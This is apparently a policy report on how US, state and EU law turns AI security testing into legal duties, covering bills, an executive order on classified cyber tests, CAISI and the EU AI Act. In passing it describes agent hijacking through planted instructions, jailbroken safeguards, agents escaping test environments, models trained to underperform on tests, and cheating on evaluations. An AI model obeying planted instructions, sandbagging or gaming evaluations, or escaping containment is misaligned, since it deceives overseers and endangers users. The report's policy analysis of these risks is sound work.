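If everyone used all the time allowed, the strategy would be ready 635 days after enactment, leaving NIST only 95 days to develop testbeds based on it. The report could arrive about two and a half years after enactment even if the first demonstration finished on the day the testbeds were due. Developers might release several generations of models in that time.

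The report would review the findings and recommend further legislation or administrative action. The findings would become binding only if Congress passed another act or an agency used a power it already had. Purchasing rules would be the easiest way to give them legal force, since the testbeds would cover systems that agencies use. But the bill doesn't tell agencies to stop buying systems that do badly, and it doesn't provide any money.

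### Putting the testing centre into law

Other bills would strengthen CAISI, the body that already does the testing. The Commerce Department created CAISI by its own decision, so the department can rename, reorganise or close it. A statute establishing CAISI would make those changes harder.

In February 2026, Republican Senator Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would create a NIST centre for AI standards and a seven-year testbed programme. According to a summary on congress.wiki, the testbeds would support red-teaming and blue-teaming, and the centre would develop voluntary testing standards. The bill would therefore revive much of what the TEST AI Act lost, but developers could still ignore the results.

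A House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte has progressed further. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice the 2026 budget. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. The committee also approved a bill for a voluntary programme to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws. This programme could alert a bank to a weakness in the model behind its email agent, if developers reported it.

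### A bill that makes testing compulsory

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make government testing, now voluntary, mandatory for AI systems that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have to join a classified testing programme at the Energy Department and provide the code, training data and parameters on request. A developer that refused, or released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

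Even this bill sets no pass mark. A developer that has taken part and supplied what the department asked for may release its system, whatever the tests found.

The findings would go into a plan for permanent oversight, which the Energy Secretary would send to Congress within 360 days and update every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing based on the test data. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. This path from findings to law is more definite than those in the other bills, but it also ends in recommendations.

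Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected that requiring disclosure under threat of penalties would in practice be regulation, and that the bill provides no new funding. The funding objection is serious because a department with too few testers might collect a developer's most valuable files and do little with them.

| Bill | Must developers take part? | Where the findings would lead | Last recorded step |
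|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act of 2025 | No | Recommendations to Congress | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, May 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 | No | Voluntary testing standards | Introduced, February 2026 |
| House bill on the testing centre | No | The centre's voluntary work | Approved in committee, June 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | Yearly oversight plan for Congress | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |

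The last entry comes from LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial tracker.

### The Senate talks of autumn 2026

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would put legal responsibility on AI developers. The bill would require companies to design safe products, Rozen reported in September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*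 (2026).

A duty to take reasonable steps could give a technical standard legal weight even if the law never named it. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs didn't carry them. Similarly, a developer that ignored a well-known NIST test might have trouble defending its choice. One that ran the test would have a better defence, but a court could still decide it should have done more.

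The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of a role for "independent judges". The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wasn't part of those talks. In October she published a plan that would connect testing to a legal duty. NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) noted that the plan had no legislative text. A committee aide said the penalties were undecided and could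 be civil or criminal.

The summer's accidents seem to have influenced legislators more directly than any test score. Cantwell wants NIST's standards to address agents that escape from test environments. Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, about five weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that he was also pressing for a committee vote in September.

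### The annual defence act

Congress passes a defence act every year, so members often use it for measures that would struggle to pass on their own. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires the Defense Department to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models, including their performance and security. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this threshold may exclude some of the most powerful systems, which might be available only to a few people.

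The act also directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI, with stricter testing for riskier ones, according to Lawfare. These clauses make testing a legal duty for the government as a user of AI, but they set no pass mark for developers.

The same act bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. CAISI had published its critical evaluation of DeepSeek less than three months earlier, and the results may have persuaded some legislators to vote for the ban. But legislators had proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, before the evaluation. The act also targets the supplier and sets no security score, so making DeepSeek's models harder to hijack would not be enough to lift the ban.

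The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence act on 8 December. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) provides for a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. Such tools might help prevent leaks, but piloting them is different from testing whether a model resists attack. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee listed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. That framework would suit the department's leaders, whose January AI strategy included the statement that "speed wins".

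### California and New York

Two states already have laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and takes account of national and international standards. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

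The developer chooses the tests and decides what result is good enough, so it can consider a NIST test and reject it. But the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promises in its framework to use a particular NIST test, that test becomes binding on that developer.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Hijacking an email agent usually causes far less harm. The act lets the state accept compliance with suitable federal rules or guidance on incident reporting in place of compliance with its own requirements, so a voluntary federal document could gain a legal role in California.

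New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the provision most likely to turn a bad test result into a legal barrier to release, but the governor negotiated changes that removed it and brought the law closer to California's. The final version requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

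### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override these state laws (pre-emption), but an executive order can't do so without authority from Congress. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal replacement. A replacement would be hard to pass, since in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

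Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft compromise in June 2026. In return for a three-year freeze on state laws, leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which also reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

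The freeze would apply to state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It would probably suspend California's rules for frontier developers, but probably not Virginia's rule on which face recognition software police may use. The bill under discussion in the Senate would also override state laws. Developers have to comply with a state's law unless Congress passes such a measure or a court blocks the law.

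The effect of pre-emption on security depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal law that required audits could extend protection to states that have none, while one that relied on voluntary testing would remove duties that developers now have.

### Should Congress write tests into law?

The most common objection is that a test in a statute would soon be out of date, as fixed lists of hijacking attacks have been. Congress is also slow to amend its laws. Versions of the TEST AI Act, which only proposes a pilot, have been before it since October 2023. Basumallik and colleagues find it understandable that the 2026 defence act left performance thresholds to the department for this reason.

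Congress could avoid the problem by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the test to an agency. For example, a law could require developers to limit hijacking, and a regulator could update the attacks used in the test every few months. Congress can even approve updates in advance, as it did in the toy law. However, a vague duty can leave too much undecided. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the defence act requires "governance structures" for AI without defining them.

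A second objection is that unelected technical experts would end up making the law. The Constitution partly limits this by requiring Congress to give an agency a principle to follow, and by letting a private body help only if the agency keeps control. The Supreme Court applied both rules in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, when it upheld a telecoms subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the charges under an agency's supervision.

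The objection still has some merit, because technical choices can decide who passes. For example, under a 70% limit on the attacks' average success rate, the agent in the American institute's hijacking exercise would have passed if testers made one attempt at each task and failed if they made 25. Legislators could set the limit and the number of attempts and let NIST choose the attacks, but they would then need to revisit both as agents improved. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives Congress even more control. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but only an act of Congress could change it. That protects against an overreaching official but makes the definition slow to change.

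Compulsory testing could also drive small firms out of the market. The start-up that avoided the cost of FIPS validation by not selling to the government could not have done so if the law had covered every sale. California's law exempts companies below a revenue limit from its main duties. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such limit and counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer. A small company that adapted a very large open-weight model could therefore face the same minimum fine as OpenAI.

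But a small company's email agent can harm a customer as much as a large company's can. Regulators could reduce the cost by having the original developer pay for tests of the model and letting companies that build on it reuse the results. Those companies would then need to test only what they had added, such as filters and connections to email. This would work only if their changes left the model's own resistance to attack intact, so a company that had retrained the model would need a fuller test.

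Finally, developers may help testers less if a bad result can keep a product off the market. Anthropic voluntarily gave government testers a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. A law can require developers to hand over a model's parameters, but it can't easily make engineers point out where they think the system is weak. Congress could have CAISI search for weaknesses in confidence while accredited laboratories run the compulsory test. Developers would need some assurance that CAISI's findings wouldn't be used against them while they fixed the problems. That protection would need a deadline so that developers couldn't use confidentiality to avoid making the repairs.

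## Can classified tests set a credible bar for releasing models?

The bills in Congress would take years to turn a test into a legal duty, if they passed at all. President Trump acted faster by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The order sets up classified tests of new models' hacking ability. Taking part is voluntary, but at least one company has since held back a public launch at the government's request.

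### What the order says

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks) to build the scheme within 60 days. Their first task was to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model.

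The NSA's director decides which models qualify, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST's director has a say in designing the process. But the order doesn't list NIST among the bodies to consult about individual models, and it doesn't mention CAISI.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't say how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so the whole delay could last much longer than a month.

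The delay is meant to give defenders a head start. A trusted partner such as a power company can use the new model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers get an equally good model. The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This kind of testing could make networks more secure even if nobody changed the model. The best evidence that it worked would be the number of flaws defenders fixed during the delay.

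The threshold only determines which models the government may examine. The order doesn't say what officials must find before a covered model can go on sale, or what happens if they find something they dislike. The threshold also considers only a model's hacking ability. An email agent that anyone could hijack and a model that gave expert help with biological weapons would both fall below it if they were bad at hacking.

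The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits officials' powers under that section but not their other legal powers, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought officials were running a disguised licensing system would have to sue under another law.

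### What the White House finished in August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the public would not see the framework and that companies that weren't invited to the meetings didn't know what was in it.

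The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official explained that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

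Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. A company that has read the framework can plan a launch around it, while a smaller rival may learn only late in development that the government expects to see its model before launch.

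| Part of the scheme | What the public can see | What publication might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and methods | Nothing (classified) | Targets and techniques of interest to spies, and questions for developers to train on |
| Threshold | Nothing (classified) | How much hacking skill worries the US government |
| Framework for access and confidentiality | What the order says it should contain | Some security arrangements |
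| Choice of trusted partners | No criteria | Very little |
| Which models are covered | No list | Companies' plans, if published before launch |

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question was practical, since outsiders couldn't tell whether the framework had required September's pause in British access to new models. They also can't tell whether the NSA's director has designated any model. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* adds that, judging by leaks, the framework doesn't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

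### How a voluntary test can act like a rule

A developer will volunteer for a test if refusing looks more expensive. Suppose waiting a month for the test would cost a company $100 million in sales, and a government order to withdraw the model would cost it $1 billion. The company comes out ahead by waiting if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than ten percentage points. Officials don't have to threaten anyone to change that estimate, because one well-known case in which they used their power may be enough.

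A secret threshold adds to the pressure. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't safely decide that its model falls below it, so it has to ask the government. The government may then see many models that turn out not to be covered.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such pressure already amounts to licensing. His argument rests mainly on what happened to two companies in the summer of 2026.

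On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company had to withdraw them from public access, presumably because an online service can't easily keep out every foreign user. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, which it did the next day.

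Conner accepts that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that the steps together do. He says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, all without explicit authority from Congress. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves.

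A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, and the order's text supports this. But companies can still wait for a government's approval even when it has no formal power to require it.

Conner gives strong evidence that the administration can take a leading model off the market and that developers know it. His evidence on how the framework operates is weaker, because every event he cites happened before the framework was finished. The clearest sign of a licensing system would be the government punishing a developer for launching a covered model without consulting it. Anthropic's case comes closest, but officials may have acted because of what its models could do, whether or not the company had consulted them. Conner himself says the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

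Conner is more worried about abuse. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and has tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without public rules, he writes, an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other party. People outside the left also worry about favouritism. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the libertarian analyst Adam Thierer said the administration's first priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic".

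A court might settle whether a particular restriction was justified, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. This exemption makes Conner's proposal more demanding than it sounds. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whatever legal authority the president uses.

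This kind of pressure can still improve security. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen its models' security before they went back on sale. A company whose product is off the market has a much stronger reason to fix security weaknesses than one that has received a confidential report. But neither side has published enough detail about the weaknesses for outsiders to judge whether the fixes justified withdrawing the models.

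### Reasons for secrecy

Some parts of a hacking test have to stay secret. A realistic task may use an unpatched software flaw, and publishing it would help criminals. The choice of tasks could also reveal which systems the NSA expects a hostile state to attack, or which techniques it uses itself. A published threshold would reveal to foreign governments how much skill American officials consider dangerous and, by implication, what they think their networks can withstand.

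Developers could also train a model to score low on the test to avoid a delay. If a developer knew that every task involved flaws in web browsers, it could train the model to do badly on browser tasks and leave its other hacking skills alone. The model would then fall below the threshold but remain about as useful to an attacker.

This argument justifies keeping the test questions secret better than it justifies keeping the procedure secret. NIST, for example, keeps the photographs in its face-recognition tests sealed but publishes the methods and results. The argument also has a gap, because the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy may therefore keep the details from independent researchers more reliably than from developers, who are the ones with a motive to train for the test.

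### What outsiders lose

Without access to the test, outsiders can't find its mistakes. Suppose a model is designated as covered if it solves at least half of a benchmark's tasks, and a particular model would solve 45% of all tasks of that kind. With 40 independent tasks, that model has about a 32% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. With 400, the chance is about 2.5%. A reader who doesn't know the number of tasks can't judge how much a designation means. The scoring rules matter as well. Cheating made METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, and other researchers could discuss that problem only because METR published it.

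The NSA's own experts may catch such errors, and a secret test is not necessarily a bad one. But the Dual_EC_DRBG affair is a good reason not to rely on the agency's word alone. Congressional committees could examine the tests in closed session. So far, according to Conner, several senators have had to write to the administration for basic information about the framework.

Secret decisions also give other developers no precedent to follow. The administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch even though UK AISI had repeatedly broken its cyber safeguards. Officials may have had good reasons. Perhaps they judged that the jailbroken model added little to what attackers could already do, or that defenders had had enough time to prepare. But they published none, so the next developer can't tell how strong its safeguards need to be, and a critic can't check whether officials treat the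 two companies alike.

A classified test has no obvious way of becoming a public standard. A federal rule can incorporate an outside document by reference only if the people it affects can reasonably obtain it. A voluntary standards body needs a text that its members can read and debate. A developer also couldn't explain a classified test in the safety framework that California requires it to publish. The government could write the test into contracts with suppliers that hold security clearances, but that would reach few of the companies that build products on these models. For wider use, someone would have to write an unclassified version that measured the same skills with different tasks.

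### Independent assessors

The NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch errors. Liu would leave the final decision with the government but bring in assessors from federally funded research centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

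The arrangement would copy FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services and federal agencies then decide whether to authorise them. The centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu admits that another layer of review would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

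The proposal deals better with pressure from developers than from the government. All the candidates depend on defence funding, and the NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre. A laboratory may hesitate to tell its main customer that a test is flawed. It would help to choose assessors with a different sponsor, such as the Energy Department's laboratories, and to publish how often the assessors and the NSA disagreed, which would reveal nothing about the tasks.

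Liu's other recommendation is easier to carry out. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. A water company, for example, might qualify because it runs essential equipment and can keep its access to the model secure. A company that met the criteria but was turned down could at least cite them in its objection. Published criteria would also make it harder for officials to reward political allies, though officials would still have some discretion in applying them.

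### CAISSI's independence and resources

CAISSI could provide a public check on the classified tests, since its mandate is to lead the unclassified ones, but its record in 2026 makes that doubtful. The centre was reportedly ordered in June to stop publishing its assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped appearing, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

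The AP's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad, however, since publication either resumed quickly or never fully stopped. CAISI's 21-page report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and the joint results on Kimi K3 came out later that month. NIST's list of the centre's output also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August; a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing; and November's draft on uplift.

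None of the 2026 assessments on NIST's list is devoted to an American model. They cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all of them Chinese. American models appear in the published reports for comparison, which gives readers some idea of their hacking ability but much less of how well their safeguards hold up. The centre has tested American models, some before their release. In 2024, under its original name, it also published results from joint tests with the British before a model's release.

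The imbalance in what CAISI publishes has an innocent explanation. It can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish whatever it finds, but it sees unreleased American models under agreements that protect the companies' secrets. Still, a buyer can read the government's criticism of Chinese products but not of American ones. Publishing a short summary of each American model's test after launch, without the jailbreaks, would correct most of this imbalance.

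The centre's independence is also in question, and its ties to the White House predate the informal reporting that the AP described in November. According to Reuters, citing The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials around April to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to them.

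Kratsios and Cairncross are also among the officials the NSA's director must consult before designating a covered model. If they supervise CAISSI's work too, its public tests will be less useful as a second opinion on the classified ones. A permanent CAISSI director could resist some of the pressure, but the centre hasn't had one since July.

A small budget also limits CAISI. Its funding is a tenth of the $100 million a year that Obernolte briefly proposed for it, and about an eighth of UK AISI's. An eighth of UK AISI's technical staff would be about 13 people, which is a rough estimate of how many CAISI can afford. They would have to cover cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and foreign models, and also write guidance. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one company it tests sees an advantage in a stronger tester.

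The work is likely to grow. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the AP reported that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. CAISSI would be an obvious candidate, but it would need more staff. CAISSI has also agreed to support the General Services Administration, which buys products for other agencies, in evaluating models for USAi, the government's shared AI platform. Those tests could affect sales without a classified threshold if the agency tells suppliers what it is measuring and rejects models that do badly.

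## How do the European Union, China and other countries write tests into law?

An American developer can usually decide how to respond to a bad test result, although officials may pressure it. The European Union and China give developers less choice, because both require testing before certain AI products go on sale and can keep a product off the market. But in both places the developer normally runs the required tests itself, and neither has set a maximum success rate for attacks that hijack an AI agent.

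### The EU's duty to resist attacks

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or works as a safety component in a medical device. An ordinary email agent isn't high-risk, but it would be if an employer used it to read applications and rank the candidates.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*. Providers, the act's term for companies that put systems on the market, must, where appropriate, guard against data poisoning, attacks on confidential data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A hidden line in a CV telling the agent to rank the applicant first would be such an input. The article gives no figure for how often an attack may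 work. It directs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring performance.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, using metrics and thresholds that they define in advance and that suit the system's purpose. If a provider set the limit at 2%, for example, its recruitment agent might pass because it followed fewer than 2% of the instructions planted in the test. For most high-risk systems, the provider also checks its own compliance and signs a declaration that the system conforms. Some systems, including certain biometric ones, need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

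A provider that fails its own test can't honestly sign the declaration until it fixes the system. This gives the result legal effect but also gives the provider a reason to run an easy test. National authorities can investigate later, order the provider to withdraw the system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Late standards, postponed duties

The act relies on harmonised standards to define "appropriate" in terms a company can check. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, which their experts draft and their national members vote on. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that the system meets the matching part of the law unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider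 that doesn't follow it must show that it complies in some other way.

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and one other body are drafting the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. It reached public consultation only on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The consultation ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. The drafters still have to deal with the comments, and the Commission has to accept the standard, before anyone gets a presumption of conformity from it.

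According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard will include "objective criteria" for judging technical solutions. These could be measured attack success rates or a checklist of precautions, which would have very different effects on an agent's security. A companion standard on quality management is further along; its formal vote closed in June 2026, according to CEN. But, like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company organises its work.

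The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before many of those duties were due to start.

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
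| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An AI agent could lose this exemption quickly or keep it for years, depending on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

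If the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission could include a hijacking test in these, but it would first need a test that different laboratories can run with similar results.

### When a known weakness blocks a sale

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on software and connected devices, may affect email agents more than the AI Act does. It applies in full from December 2027 and covers many products that aren't high-risk AI. Manufacturers must test their products' security regularly and must not put them on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A test that finds such a vulnerability could therefore block a sale, even without an agreed pass mark.

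This rule is hard to apply to agent hijacking. If a tester shows that a planted email can make an agent run a malicious file, the manufacturer arguably knows of an exploitable vulnerability. But attacks succeeded against every model in the two public hijacking competitions, so a strict reading could keep every such agent off the market. A loose reading could let manufacturers treat hijacking as an unavoidable property of language models and do little about it. Regulators will probably have to decide which protections around the model are enough, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent runs anything it has downloaded.

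The European Parliament and Council added a clause to the AI Act confirming that a high-risk system can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must cover those requirements, so manufacturers avoid duplicate paperwork but must still protect the system against attacks specific to AI.

### What a sandbox report is worth

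Each EU country must have a regulatory sandbox for AI by August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. A company and an authority agree on a plan, and the company develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. Participants that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, but they remain liable for any damage they cause.

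At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results, which the company can use as evidence of compliance. According to the act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" to speed up their assessments. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because they can still reach a different conclusion. The clause attaches no penalty to a bad report, but the authority can suspend testing if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

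Most exit reports may stay private. The Commission and the board of national regulators can read one only if the company agrees, and it can be published only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*. Authorities must publish annual reports on what they have learned from their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports. Authorities can use these reports to recommend changes to the act, which gives sandbox findings a possible but slow route into law.

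### Europe's public testing facilities

The EU also funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which let companies try AI products in realistic conditions. A company might test a robot on a working production line or a diagnostic tool with a hospital's data. Four networks of these facilities started in 2023, covering manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities. They have a combined budget of more than €220 million from the EU and national sources.

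These facilities exist mainly to help products reach the market. They have no public security ranking comparable to NIST's face-recognition results, and customers' success stories don't show how many weaknesses the facilities found or how many the companies fixed. The facilities may have made individual products more secure, but outsiders can't measure the effect. Passing their tests also gives no presumption of conformity. Authorities running sandboxes should direct companies to the facilities where relevant, so the results can appear in an exit report.

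*Article 84* of the AI Act also requires the European Commission to designate one or more Union AI testing support structures. Under an EU law on product inspections, these bodies would test products for market surveillance authorities, develop new methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. Those authorities can order a product's withdrawal, so a bad result could have much greater consequences than one from the American testing centre. The act sets no deadline for designating these bodies.

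### From a facility to a standard

No public record shows that a particular finding from a European testing facility was used in a technical standard. The published scope of prEN 18282 repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word, which suggests that the drafters started from the law. Experts at the facilities may have contributed what they learned, but the scope does not mention any tests.

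The clearest documented route to a European AI security standard began with the British government's code of practice, which became the basis for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). ETSI didn't write it as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so following it doesn't create a presumption that a system meets Article 15.

Spain is a partial example of how findings can reach guidance. It started a pilot sandbox with 12 high-risk systems, and in late 2025 its AI agency published compliance guides from the pilot, including one on cybersecurity. The guides aren't binding, but they could still inform inspectors and standards committees, especially if the agency explained which problems in the pilot led to which advice.

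### The AI Office's power to test models

The EU regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk, meaning that the model's reach or abilities could cause harm across the EU. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and protect the models from theft.

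Under a more detailed code of practice from July 2025, developers are generally expected to bring in outside evaluators, so a voluntary test by UK AISI might help a developer meet a duty under EU law. The Commission can accept the code as adequate for showing compliance, but the European Parliament and Council noted that codes of practice don't give a presumption of conformity.

Since August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also been able to test them itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to do so to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the board of national regulators. Developers don't have to submit every new model for approval.

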